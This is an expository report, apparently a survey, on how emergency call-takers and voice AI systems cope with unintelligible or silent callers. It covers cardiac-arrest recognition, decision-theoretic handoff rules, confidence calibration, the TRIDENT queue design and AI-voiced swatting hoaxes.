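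The evidence for the technique seems to come more from experience than from experiments. It would be easy to program, since software can say the same sentence in the same tone as often as necessary, but a caller who hears it three times from a machine may think the machine is stuck.

Call-takers also warn against pressing on with questions. Anselmo's *Responding To Reluctant Callers* (2026) describes callers who keep saying "just send someone here" and can go from uncooperative to outraged in seconds if the questions continue. Coose's *The Angry Caller* advises call-takers to notice when a conversation has become an argument, stop, and say "Let me see if I understand you correctly." That sentence is a narrow repair, like "Fourteen Mill Lane?", and it also shows the caller that somebody has been listening. Both writers draw on their own work rather than on measurements.

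### Why trained people miss a cardiac arrest

In Kirby and colleagues' review, the most common obstacle to recognizing a cardiac arrest is the patient's breathing. Someone whose heart has stopped may keep gasping for several minutes, which doctors call agonal breathing. A caller who sees this may truthfully report that the patient is breathing, and the call-taker, who can't see the patient, has to rely on that report. Contradictory answers about whether the patient is conscious are another obstacle. In one American study, callers had given them in 54% of the arrests that call-takers missed.

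Callers also don't use a standard set of words. In *Spontaneous trigger words associated with confirmed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Tamminen, Lydén and colleagues (2020) looked for phrases that indicate cardiac arrest in 80 Finnish emergency calls, 51 of which involved one. They counted only what callers said without being asked.

| Caller's description | Cardiac arrest (51 calls) | No cardiac arrest (29 calls) |
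|---|---|---|
| Wheezing | 17 | 5 |
| Collapsed or fallen down | 12 | 2 |
| Not breathing | 9 | 1 |
| Blue | 9 | 1 |
| Snoring | 1 | 6 |

No phrase was significantly associated with a real cardiac arrest, though the sample was small and "not breathing" may well be a better sign than this result suggests. But fewer than one in five callers volunteered that phrase when there was an arrest, so software that waited for it would miss most cases. The most common word, the Finnish *korisee*, is hard to translate. It is given as "wheezing", but here it means something closer to a death rattle than to asthma. In one of the two arrests that the dispatchers missed, it was the only clue the caller volunteered.

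Alfsen, Møller and colleagues (2015), in *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls*, analysed recordings of 21 calls to the Copenhagen centre from December 2012. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in eight and missed it in 13. In all eight, the caller was with the patient or could talk to someone who was, and the paper concludes that distance is a barrier. Distance can't be the main barrier, though, because the caller was with the patient in nine of the 13 missed arrests.

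In one quoted exchange from a missed cardiac arrest, the dispatcher asked whether an unconscious man's chest was moving properly, and the caller replied, "I would think so." Dispatchers tended to drop the cardiac arrest questions once a caller said that the patient was breathing. They were also less careful when the caller was a health professional. A nursing home worker described a man as "fairly unconscious" and breathing "now and then", and the dispatcher said that was settled and ended the call.

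In a call that went well, the dispatcher asked whether a man was breathing, and the caller said "Well" and paused. The dispatcher took the hesitation as a no and told the caller to start resuscitation. A transcript might include only the word "well" and leave out the pause.

Some services have replaced the vague question about breathing with a request to check something the caller can observe. Kirby and colleagues report that recognition of cardiac arrest improved when dispatchers in Paris asked callers to put a hand on the patient's belly, and when an American service asked callers to time the patient's breathing over ten seconds. Asking about breathing before pursuing the caller's account also seems to help. In a study of 434 American calls, dispatchers who started with the caller's account recognised cardiac arrests later.

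It's less clear how much following the script helps. Several studies in the review attribute missed arrests to call-takers who departed from it or never asked about breathing. But a Finnish study found that dispatchers followed the protocol on consciousness and breathing in only 52% of cases, and were no more likely to recognise an arrest when they did. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their figures.

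Human performance also varies, so a machine has no single standard to match. Tamminen and colleagues cite a review in which dispatchers recognised 73.9% of cardiac arrests overall, and between 14.1% and 96.9% in individual studies. The range is wide partly because the studies defined "recognised" differently. Even so, a vendor that claims its system is as good as a human call-taker should say which call-takers it means.

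### Location first

Written procedures deal with poor communication mainly by putting the most important questions first, so that the call is still useful if it ends early. Texas A&M EMS, a university ambulance service, tells dispatchers in *Receiving a Request for Service* (2021) to get the location, a verified callback number, and the main complaint, then send the ambulance before asking detailed medical questions.

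The Finnish calls show why it makes sense to send help on partial information. In 34 of the 51 confirmed arrests, the dispatcher began to suspect an arrest only after the ambulance was on its way. If dispatchers had held the ambulance until they understood the problem, those patients would have waited longer for help.

Texas A&M EMS also requires dispatchers to speak to the patient before cancelling an ambulance, and to confirm twice that the patient doesn't want it. If someone else made the call and the dispatcher can't reach the patient, the ambulance still goes. In Dallas, the ambulance was delayed because the nurse couldn't reach the patient, but under this rule it would still have been sent. Texas A&M EMS is a small service, though, and the same caution would cost a large city more.

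Putting the location first doesn't guarantee a good result. *Something really weird has happened* (2015) analyses a call that ended in tragedy after details such as the caller's identity and location repeatedly drew attention away from the potential danger. Some callers can't answer even the first question. In August 2012, Deanna Cook called 911 in Dallas while a man was attacking her. According to True Crime News' *Deanna Cook, murdered while making 911 call, prompts change to Texas emergency-response system*, the call-taker responded to her screams by asking which service she needed and what the address was. Police Magazine's *Texas Woman Found Dead Two Days After 911 Call* (2012) reports that family and friends found her body two days later. A procedure that records only answers to questions may leave out the information in a caller's screams.

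Telling callers that help is coming doesn't always keep them on the line either. In one of the Danish calls, the dispatcher said an ambulance was already on its way and asked what colour the patient's face was. His wife said she had to go, told the dispatcher "You have to come", and hung up.

A verified number lets the call-taker ring back when a call drops. This can fail if the caller is using the phone to ring someone else, or has an old mobile with no service plan, which can reach 911 in the United States but can't receive calls. It can also be dangerous, since a ringing phone may give away someone who is hiding. A voice system that rings back automatically would need to take account of what it heard before the call dropped.

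### Interpreters and text messages

When caller and call-taker don't share a language, the call-taker can bring an interpreter onto the line. The American Scholar's *Emergencies in Spanish* explains that if nobody knows which language the caller is speaking, an operator at the interpreting service has to identify it first. The article also retells an interpreter's account of a woman who whispered in Spanish that a man was going to kill her. Even with a shared language, the interpreter could barely make out her words.

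Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that translation services can significantly delay the emergency response, and that people with limited English may hesitate to call because they fear being misunderstood. Their own survey probably understates the problem, since 246 of its 253 respondents gave English as their language.

Text messages help people who can't safely speak, and a typed street name can't be misheard. Nashville DEC, the city's emergency communications department, describes a domestic violence case in which a call-taker and the victim exchanged 46 messages before officers confirmed that she was safe. The main drawback seems to be that each question and answer takes much longer than in speech. The call-taker also can't hear background sounds or the person's tone of voice.

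A caller who is moved to text can lose access to an interpreter. NENA (2025), the US association that writes standards for 911 centres, notes that the national crisis line, 988, offers telephone interpreting in 290 languages besides English and Spanish, but text and chat only in those two.

Text also fails if the person receiving it doesn't recognise it. Before mobile phones, deaf people called 911 on text telephones, which send typed characters over an ordinary phone line. In the Los Angeles Times' *Wife Dies After Police Hang Up on 911 Call*, a police captain said an operator had mistakenly hung up on one such call, delaying help by about ten minutes. The caller, a 79-year-old man whose wife was dying of heart failure, waited for a reply without realising that the operator hadn't received his message. *A 911 Plea That Failed as Wife Died Brings Suit*, from the same paper, describes a similar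 case in San Diego, where a man tried at least three times to get through on his text telephone. A fallback therefore needs to confirm to the caller that the message has arrived.

### Silent calls and "press 55"

Britain has a standard procedure for people who call 999 from a mobile and can't speak. An operator first asks which service they need, and may ask them to cough or tap the phone. According to Midlothian Council's *Domestic abuse* page, the operator connects the call to the police if anything sounds suspicious. If the operator can't tell whether the caller needs help, the call goes to an automated system called the Silent Solution, which plays a 20-second recording telling the caller to press 55 to reach the police. If the caller doesn't press 55, the system ends the call, according to *Make Yourself Heard*, a guide from the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales.

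Pressing 55 connects the caller to a police call handler, who listens for signs of danger and may ask yes-or-no questions. Pressing 55 doesn't automatically share the caller's location, according to Norwich City Council's *The Silent Solution*. Landline calls don't go through this system, because accidental calls from landlines are rare and the line provides a location. If the operator hears background noise on a silent landline call, they may connect it to the police.

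The system exists because of the number of silent calls. Early in the Covid pandemic, IOPC's *If you’re at risk of domestic abuse, remember the Silent Solution* put it at 20,000 a day. Operators sent about 5,000 of those to the automated system, which detected 55 only about 50 times. That is 1% of the calls that reached the recording, and 0.25% of all silent calls. (Police Professional's *IOPC launches national campaign to raise awareness of ‘Silent Solution’* gives 1% as the share of all silent calls, which doesn't fit these figures.)

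Most of the other 4,950 were probably accidents or hoaxes, but the count can't show how many came from people who needed help and didn't press the keys. One such caller, Kerry Power, believed a silent 999 call would be enough to bring the police, according to Police Professional. She didn't respond to the operator or press 55, so the system ended the call and nobody told the local force. Her former partner rang the police later that morning to say he had strangled her.

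A key press is a good fallback for callers who know about it, can hear the recording and have a free hand. But a caller who is unconscious, or who has hidden the phone under a pillow, will be as silent as an accidental call from a pocket. Under the Silent Solution, that silence is taken to mean that nobody needs help, while the Texas ambulance service keeps its crew on the way when it can't reach the patient. Each rule suits its own calls, because the Texas dispatchers already have a request and a location, and the British operators may have neither.

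## When to act, ask again or hand over: the decision in theory

The Texas ambulance service and the British operators treat silence in opposite ways because a mistake has different consequences for each. Decision theory puts such comparisons into numbers. For each option, one multiplies the loss from a mistake by its probability and adds any other losses. The best option is the one with the lowest total. For a phone call, this gives a rule for when a voice system should act on its interpretation, ask again or hand over.

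### Acting or handing over

Suppose a system's interpretation is right with probability p. Acting on a wrong interpretation costs W, which is mostly harm to the patient. Handing the call to a person costs H, which includes the caller's wait and the delay to other callers. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)W, so the system should act only if

(1 − p) × W < H, or equivalently p > 1 − H/W

If W = 1,000 and H = 60, the system should act only when p is above 0.94. These values, like the others in this worked example, are illustrative and in arbitrary units. The transcript "my husband is breathing" has a confidence score of 0.87, which is below that threshold. Even if the score were accurate, acting on the transcript would have an expected loss of 130, more than twice the loss from a handoff.

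The idea goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. Chow's rule is usually written with a single number c, the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error, which here is H/W, or 0.06. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to know p exactly. If c is 0.2, the system should answer whenever p is above 0.8, so it makes the same choice at 0.88 as at 0.96. A confidence score therefore has to be accurate near the threshold, and errors elsewhere do less damage.

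The cut-off for p depends only on how bad a handoff is relative to acting on a mistake, and it is sensitive to that ratio. With W = 10,000, the system would need p above 0.994, which few systems could reach on a bad line. Choosing the ratio means deciding how much harm to accept, so the choice shouldn't fall to an engineer by default. A vendor that sets a cut-off of 0.7 has already made that choice, perhaps without noticing, because under this rule 0.7 is right only if a handoff is 30% as bad as acting on a mistake.

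W also depends on what the system is about to do, so a single confidence threshold can't suit every action. Wrongly treating a man as breathing may kill him, while wrongly treating him as not breathing wastes an ambulance trip and may lead to some unnecessary chest compressions. Suppose W is 1,000 for the first mistake and 100 for the second. With H still at 60, the system should treat him as breathing only if the chance that he isn't is below 6%, and send an ambulance if that chance is above 40%. Between 6% and 40%, it should hand over or ask.

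By the same reasoning, obeying every alert in the Copenhagen trial would have meant 28 extra ambulance dispatches for each additional arrest recognised. That would be worthwhile only if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily, which many people would say it is.

### Asking again

Asking costs A, for the time and the strain on the caller. It succeeds with probability q and leaves a cost R, because even a clear answer carries some risk of error. With W at 1,000, a system that ends up 99% sure still has an expected cost of 10, so R = 10 is a reasonable value. If asking fails, assume that the system hands over. The expected cost of asking is then

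A + qR + (1 − q)H

This is lower than H only if A < q(H − R). With A = 15, it gives these results:

| Situation | Chance that asking works (q) | Cost of asking first | Cost of handing over now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person is free (H = 60) | 0.5 | 50 | 60 | Ask |
| A person is free (H = 60) | 0.2 | 65 | 60 | Hand over |
| All staff are busy (H = 300) | 0.2 | 257 | 300 | Keep asking |

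The break-even point is q = 0.3 when a person is free and about 0.05 when everyone is busy.

Being able to ask also raises the threshold for acting. With a person free and q at 0.5, asking has an expected loss of 50, so the system should act only if p is above 0.95. The difference is bigger when all staff are busy. If the system could only act or hand over, H = 300 would lower the threshold to 0.70, and the system would take far more risks just because the centre was short of staff. If it can also ask a question that has an even chance of working, asking has an expected loss of 170 and the threshold goes back up to 0.83.

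In the busy case, the system should put the caller in the queue at the first failure and ask its questions during the wait. This adds little delay, whereas finishing the questions first would make the caller join the queue later. The system can also pass any information it gathers to the call-taker.

### Why a second try is less likely to work

When the system asks again and still cannot understand the caller, that second failure is evidence about what caused the first. A cough or a passing lorry is gone a few seconds later, but a running fan, an unfamiliar accent or slurred speech is still there. Each further failure makes it more likely that the cause will last.

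Suppose that, after a first failure, half of callers have a passing problem and half have a lasting one. Repeating the question works 80% of the time for the first group and 20% for the second, so the overall chance of success, q, is 0.5. If the repeat fails, four in five of the remaining callers have a lasting problem, and q drops to 0.32. After another failure it is about 0.24. If a person is free to take the call and the break-even point is 0.3, the system should repeat the question once, has little to gain or lose by repeating it a second time, and should then hand over. These figures are invented, but the result is close to the common practice of transferring callers after three failures in a row, so that practice isn't unreasonable for an ordinary line. Higher stakes or a worse line would justify fewer attempts.

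The system may also do better to change the question. The calculation assumes that it repeats the same one, but a caller whose accent the recogniser cannot understand when they give a street name may have no trouble with "press 1 if he is awake". Designers need experiments that measure how often each kind of question works before they can put a realistic value on q.

### When the cost of a person changes by the minute

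H depends on how many call-takers are free. Chow's rule can allow for this. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the cost of declining varies from case to case and the threshold changes with it.

*Complementary computing* (Horvitz and Paek, 2007) worked out when a real telephone service should act, ask again or hand over to an operator. Microsoft employees rang VoiceDialer and said a colleague's name, which the system tried to find among more than 20,000 entries. In about 60,000 logged calls, it put 45% of callers through, while 25% pressed a key for an operator and 13% hung up. The system gave up after a fixed number of mistakes.

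Horvitz and Paek replaced the fixed rule with statistical models trained on the logs. After each thing the caller said, the models estimated how the call would end and how long it would take. They used the top confidence score, how the scores were spread across the candidate names, and whether the same name kept coming up. After a caller's first attempt, the predicted outcome was correct 86% of the time, 17 percentage points better than guessing from overall statistics.

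The new policy transfers a caller if the expected time with the machine, including any later wait for an operator, is longer than the wait for an operator now. When the researchers replayed logged calls assuming no wait for an operator, the policy immediately transferred everyone who had eventually asked for one. As the assumed wait rose towards two minutes, it transferred fewer callers.

An emergency service could use the method, but not the values it assigns to outcomes. The main model scored outcomes only by time, and it assumed that the operator would give immediate, accurate help. The worst outcome was a slow call to a colleague. The researchers also never tested the policy on live callers.

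The 2007 model also assumed that one more transfer doesn't noticeably lengthen the queue. That may be fair for a large company, but in a centre with four call-takers, each transfer delays another caller. In *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models*, Paek and Horvitz (2004) combined predictions of failure with a model of the operators' queue. Estimating H during a storm, when hundreds of people may call at once, would require something similar.

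### Is the confidence score a probability?

The rule depends on p, the actual probability that the interpretation is right, but the system has only a confidence score. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when the probability estimates are wrong. It proposes separate thresholds for different kinds of answer, which also suit the case of the breathing patient.

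To check calibration, researchers sort words into groups by confidence score and compare the average score in each group with the share of words that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of words in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, measured calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated system, in a recogniser they had trained on audiobooks. The raw confidence scores had an error of 1.67% on other audiobooks and 23.84% on recordings that US volunteers had made for a public collection. In the worst group of words from the volunteer recordings, the scores were off by 47 points.

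An error of that size would make the decision rule unreliable. If a score of 0.94 meant only a 0.70 chance of being correct, acting would have an expected loss of 300, compared with 60 for a handoff. The recogniser was trained on a few hundred hours of carefully read speech, so commercial systems with much broader training should do better on the volunteers' recordings. But speech from a panicked caller on a bad line may differ as much from their training data as the volunteers' recordings did from this recogniser's.

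A recogniser's scores are misleading on unfamiliar speech because they only measure how likely each candidate is relative to the others. The recogniser divides a total probability of 1 among the words or word pieces in its vocabulary, even if the sound resembles none of them. One candidate may then get a high score because it fits the surrounding words much better than the rest. On speech like the training data, the highest-scoring candidate is usually right, but on other speech it may only be the best of several poor matches.

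Heavy noise has a similar effect. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested a mid-sized English version of Whisper on 400 sentences at 29 levels of noise. Accuracy began to fall sharply when the noise became louder than the speech, but the confidence scores still matched accuracy fairly well until the speech was about 5 to 10 decibels quieter than the noise. In louder noise, 10% to 20% of word pieces in the transcripts were wrong and had a confidence above 0.7. The true share is probably higher, because the team first removed obvious hallucinated text.

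Few callers will be in noise that loud. The more relevant finding may be that even when speech was clearly louder than the noise, by 5 to 10 decibels, 5% of word pieces were wrong yet scored above 0.7. This Whisper model dates from 2022, but Galbraith and colleagues' design also uses a mid-sized Whisper.

Commercial services have the same trouble with ordinary recordings. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings and looked for the confidence threshold that best separated right words from wrong ones. Even with the best threshold for each recording, the scores missed about half the errors, and about half the words they flagged were correct. The average best threshold ranged from 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google, so a threshold of 0.7 copied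 from one product to another could be much too strict or too lax.

A word that the recogniser leaves out has no score. For this reason, Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 missing words from their analysis, and Jia and Van hamme also excluded missing words from theirs. If the recogniser drops the "not" from "he is not breathing", every word left in the transcript may be correct and have a high score.

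### Repairing the scores

The simplest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the recogniser's raw scores by a number above 1 before turning them into probabilities. This spreads the probability more evenly without changing which word is most likely. Huo and colleagues trained a small program to identify word pieces whose scores were likely to be overconfident and applied the scaling only to those. In heavy noise, the share of word pieces that were wrong but scored above 0.7 fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. However, the test used the same type of noise that the program was trained on.

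Jia and Van hamme built a separate program that estimates confidence from how each word ranked against the alternatives. On the volunteers' recordings, it reduced the calibration error only from 23.84% to 18.62%. After training on 20,000 of those volunteers' utterances, it reached 2.27%, with no change to the recogniser. The method therefore works well for a service with thousands of accurately transcribed calls of its own, which very few emergency services have. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) had more success without data from the target speakers. They retrained Whisper to score a transcript against the audio, and the large version beat a conventional confidence program on all eight sets of unfamiliar recordings.

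*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* found that confidence scores varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance, so scores that are accurate for calm callers may not be accurate for frightened ones.

Even a perfect score for the transcript covers only part of p, because a language model still has to interpret the words. If the transcript and the interpretation each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is only about 90%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading language models in July 2026 by asking each to state its confidence in its answers. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several models were reasonably accurate but scored worse on calibration than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true odds of being right.

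Part of the problem seems to be that language models are biased towards their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence. A voice system could easily do this when it checks its interpretation of a call, although nobody seems to have tried it on calls.

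Models that take in audio directly may have no reliable transcript score, so researchers measure uncertainty in other ways. One method, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Another asks the model whether its own answer is correct. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five methods on three such models. On ordinary questions about recordings, semantic entropy and self-checking were generally better than methods based on word probabilities. On questions that the recording couldn't answer, which are closer to the case of an unintelligible caller, the best method depended on the model. Self-checking worked well for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B but was little better than guessing for its smaller version.

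Kuan and colleagues also sent the doubtful questions to a slower, step-by-step mode of answering. This helped only where the slower mode was already more accurate. On one test it was less accurate, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Similarly, handing over a call helps only if the person taking it does better than the machine. Someone who doesn't speak the caller's language, or who takes the call with no information, may do no better, so H should include the mistakes that people make.

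### What conformal prediction can promise

Conformal prediction allows a system to offer a guarantee even when its confidence scores are inaccurate. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a city has 99 recordings of callers saying a street name, and knows the right name in each. For every recording, the city computes how badly the system did, for example 1 minus the probability that it gave to the right street. It sorts these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If that number is 0.93, then for each new call the system lists every street with a probability of at least 0.07. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the general recipe. With n recordings and an acceptable miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1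 − α), rounded up, and then

P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The size of the set suggests what to do next. If the set contains three streets, the system can ask which one the caller means. If it contains 200, the system should hand over the call or try another way to get the location.

The 90% guarantee covers all calls together, so it doesn't by itself justify acting when the set contains only one street. The system could be right less than 90% of the time in those cases and more often when the set is larger. It can also do worse for a minority of callers. If one caller in ten has an unfamiliar accent, and the set includes the right street for 54% of those callers and 94% of the rest, the overall figure is still 90%. A city could calibrate separately for each group, but it would need enough recordings from each one and a way to tell which group a caller belongs to.

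*Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) explains that the guarantee also requires the calibration examples and the new ones to be exchangeable, though it needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. Roughly, a new call must be as likely as any other to have been among the 99 calibration examples. This fails if the city calibrated on volunteers in a quiet office, or if a hurricane changes who is calling and the background noise. A call that no person could understand also has no known right answer, so it can't be in the calibration set, which makes the guarantee least trustworthy for the callers who most need it.

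Conformal prediction's guarantee can become too weak to be useful for whole sentences. *CoVeR* (2025) notes that when an earlier method builds a sentence piece by piece, with a guarantee of 1 − α at each step, the guarantee for all L pieces is only (1 − α)^L. At 95% per piece, that is about 60% for ten pieces and 36% for twenty. Conformal prediction therefore suits a question with a short list of possible answers, such as street names or yes and no, much better than a caller's whole account.

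### TRIDENT and the queue

TRIDENT, a design that Galbraith and colleagues published in December 2025, treats a low-confidence transcript as a sign that the caller may be in serious trouble, since stress may have pushed them towards creole. Software can measure distress in a voice without recognising the words, so if confidence falls while distress rises, a person should listen to the call straight away.

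The design is mainly for disasters, when every dispatcher is busy. The system asks each caller in the queue to describe the problem, and the caller speaks for 15 to 30 seconds. Software then computes three signals and reorders the queue. It runs without an internet connection on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, and takes 45 to 60 seconds. That is far too slow for a conversation, but these callers are already waiting.

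The first signal is the recogniser's confidence, which counts as high at 0.7 or above. The second is the urgency of the words, which a language model rates from 0 to 100. A pothole scores 10, a spreading house fire 50 and children trapped in a fire 80. A score of 50 or more counts as high. The third is vocal distress, which ranges from 0 to 1 and counts as high above 0.5.

| Confidence | Urgency of the words | Vocal distress | Place in the queue |
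|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Immediate |
| High | High | Low | Elevated, within 1 to 2 minutes |
| High | Low | High | Moderate |
| High | Low | Low | Routine |
| Low | High | High | Immediate |
| Low | High | Low | Elevated, within 1 to 2 minutes |
| Low | Low | High | Immediate |
| Low | Low | Low | Standard queue, with a check of the audio |

Low confidence changes the outcome in the seventh row. A distressed caller whose words seem minor gets moderate priority if the transcript looks reliable and the highest priority if it doesn't. A shortcut moves a call to the top of the queue after about 12 seconds if distress is above 0.8 and confidence is below 0.4, or if distress is above 0.9 regardless of confidence. TRIDENT only orders the queue, and a dispatcher still decides how serious each case is.

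This fits the decision rule quite well. Low confidence makes acting on the transcript more dangerous, and distress is some evidence that a mistake would be serious, so both are reasons to hand over. But Galbraith and colleagues haven't tested the design on emergency calls, which they call its most critical limitation. They trained the recogniser on BBC Caribbean broadcasts, haven't compared the queue order with the judgement of experienced dispatchers, and haven't properly tuned the thresholds. Tuning matters because a low-confidence flag can't do much to order a queue if most messages have it. In the Indiana radio recordings, Whisper's median confidence was about 50%, so a cut-off of 70% would have flagged more than half the messages.

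### Calm callers with grave emergencies

Ranking callers by distress can penalise people who stay calm. TRIDENT addresses this with the second signal, which moves a calm caller up if the words are urgent. This should work for a nurse who clearly reports a cardiac arrest, but it works less well when the transcript is wrong. If the recogniser mistakenly transcribes "my husband is breathing" with high confidence and the caller sounds steady, the call may well end up in the routine queue, and nothing in the design would reveal the mistake.

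The last row of the table is harder to defend. It sends a caller who is calm but unintelligible to the standard queue, because the design treats the call as a probable technical fault. But someone having a stroke can also sound this way, since their speech is slurred and they may not realise that anything is wrong. So can a caller who is hiding and whispering, because a whisper is quiet and has no pitch and would probably score low for distress. The table also contradicts the design's own rule, which flags a call for human review when confidence is below 0.4. The flag is the better rule, because a steady voice is not a good reason to make a caller wait when the system has no idea what they said.

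### How good is the distress score?

Software is poor at judging emotion on real emergency calls, but Galbraith and colleagues use it only to order the queue, and even a weak signal can help with that. Suppose, using invented figures, that one waiting caller in ten has a life-threatening emergency, and that 60% of those callers sound distressed, compared with 30% of the others. A distressed caller then has about an 18% chance of having a life-threatening emergency and a calm one about 6%, so taking the distressed callers first makes sense if nothing else is known. But 40% of the callers with life-threatening emergencies sound calm, and they would wait longer.

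TRIDENT's particular score also has a flaw that testing would probably have exposed. It combines four measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

distress = 0.30 × raised pitch + 0.35 × variation in pitch + 0.20 × loudness + 0.15 × irregular vibration

The software judges whether pitch is raised by comparing it with a baseline for the caller's sex, which it infers from the average pitch of the first three seconds. An average below 165 hertz counts as male, with a baseline of 120, and anything higher counts as female, with a baseline of 200. A man who is already terrified when he starts speaking may have a pitch of 200 hertz, the figure Galbraith and colleagues cite from real emergencies. The software would class him as a woman speaking normally and give him zero for raised pitch. His total could then not exceed 0.70, so he could not qualify for the shortcut, however frightened he sounded.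 Galbraith and colleagues acknowledge that some bias between the sexes may remain and suggest measuring how pitch changes during the call instead, but that won't help much if the caller is frightened from the first word.

### Hoax calls with synthetic voices

If a distressed voice moves a call up the queue, someone can fake a distressed voice. Swatting means reporting a false emergency so that armed police go to somebody's home or school. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reports that swatters increasingly use AI to create voices and sound effects that make their calls very believable. In a 2026 survey by APCO International, an association for emergency communications staff, most of the US centres that responded had experienced at least one swatting incident in the previous year. Many had no written procedure for handling swatting, and respondents named synthetic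 audio as one of the problems.

Synthetic voices also make hoaxes easy to repeat. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* describes Torswats, a seller on Telegram who posted recordings of false emergency calls in computer-generated voices. According to the database, Torswats charged $75 to close a school and $50 to have police handcuff someone and search their house. A hoaxer who knew TRIDENT's rules could choose a shaky, high-pitched voice and add noise to lower the confidence score.

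A hoaxer who gets to the top of the queue only reaches a person sooner, and the dispatcher still decides what to send. Genuine callers lose some time, which matters in a disaster, but an ordinary queue wouldn't stop the hoax either. The danger is much greater if a system may send police by itself, because no confidence score shows whether a report is true. The probability p covers only whether the system understood the caller, so a hoaxer with a clear synthetic voice could score 0.99.

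A sincere caller can report a false emergency, so checking whether the caller's voice is synthetic isn't enough. In November 2025, a frightened woman in Lawrence, Kansas, called 911 after a call from her mother's number convinced her that someone was threatening her mother with a gun. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) reports that officers tracked the phone and stopped a car before they learned that the call to her had been an AI scam.

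Other evidence is more useful than the caller's voice for spotting a hoax. The FBI lists internet phone numbers and calls to non-emergency lines as warning signs, since swatters who use internet services may be unable to dial 911 directly. It advises people to consider the signs together and in context. This matters for voice AI because US centres have been putting it on non-emergency lines. But many honest callers also use those lines and internet phones, so neither sign justifies ignoring a call.

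The New Mexico Public Education Department's *Characteristics of Swatting Calls* (2024) adds that a hoax is often the only call about the incident, and recommends ringing the location to check. A lone call is a useful warning sign when the report is of a school shooting, which dozens of people would normally call about, but not when someone has collapsed at home, where one call is normal. Police can check whether a call is a hoax while they respond. The University of Washington's police say that officers had to treat each threat as real until they knew otherwise.

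Checkable details can also expose a hoax. WUWM (2023) reported on a wave of school hoaxes in which one caller named a classroom and a teacher that didn't exist. Officials also said some of the callers had a foreign accent. But a system that learned to treat an accent as a sign of a hoax would move genuine callers down the queue, including the Caribbean callers TRIDENT is meant to help.

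## Experiments on machines that ask the caller again

Asking again is worthwhile only if it is reasonably likely to work. Researchers began measuring how often it works in the early 2000s, on booking and navigation systems with weak speech recognisers. More recent experiments test agents built around large language models.

### Ten ways to recover

Bohus and Rudnicky ran the most detailed comparison in 2005, in an experiment with a room-booking system. For one group of callers, the system chose at random among ten responses whenever it could not understand them. The researchers then checked whether the system correctly understood the caller's next reply.

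| What the system did | Next reply understood |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Gave a long help message | 58.5% |
| Gave short examples of what to say | 56.5% |
| Repeated its own question | 49.2% |
| Explained the question and gave examples | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Explained the question at more length | 37.7% |
| Said only that it might not have understood | 35.7% |
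| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

The system used each response only 46 to 90 times, so responses in neighbouring rows may not really differ, but the top six did significantly better than the bottom four.

Moving on probably worked because a new question gets a different answer, which may avoid whatever went wrong the first time. But the table shows only whether the system understood the next reply, not whether it recovered the missing fact. A system that moves on from "Is he breathing?" to "Which floor are you on?" could score well without getting an answer about the man's breathing. On an emergency line, it would have to return to the question or get the same fact another way.

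The help messages would probably be less useful today, because a language model can handle most wording that the system's grammar didn't cover. About 30% of the non-understandings arose because callers used words outside that grammar, such as "erase" for "cancel", or asked for something the system couldn't do.

"Please repeat" did badly partly because the system used it at random. For a second group of callers, a researcher listened in and picked the response within a second or two. Requests to repeat then worked 53.0% of the time, presumably because the researcher saved them for problems that repeating could solve, such as noise from a slamming door.

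The people the recogniser understood least gained the most from a well-chosen response. Non-native speakers of English completed 31.6% of their bookings when the system responded at random and 57.4% when the researcher chose the response, while native speakers completed 85.2% either way. Only 12 non-native speakers took part, so the size of the gain is uncertain. After a random response, the system understood the next reply 56.4% of the time for native speakers and 34.4% for non-native speakers. In the worked example with a call-taker free, asking was better than an immediate handoff only if it worked more than 30% of the time. For a caller with an unfamiliar accent, a badly chosen question may therefore be hardly better than handing off immediately.

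When the system asked callers to repeat themselves, only 31% used the same words again, so software that lines up the two attempts word by word would often have nothing to match.

### Asking about the task

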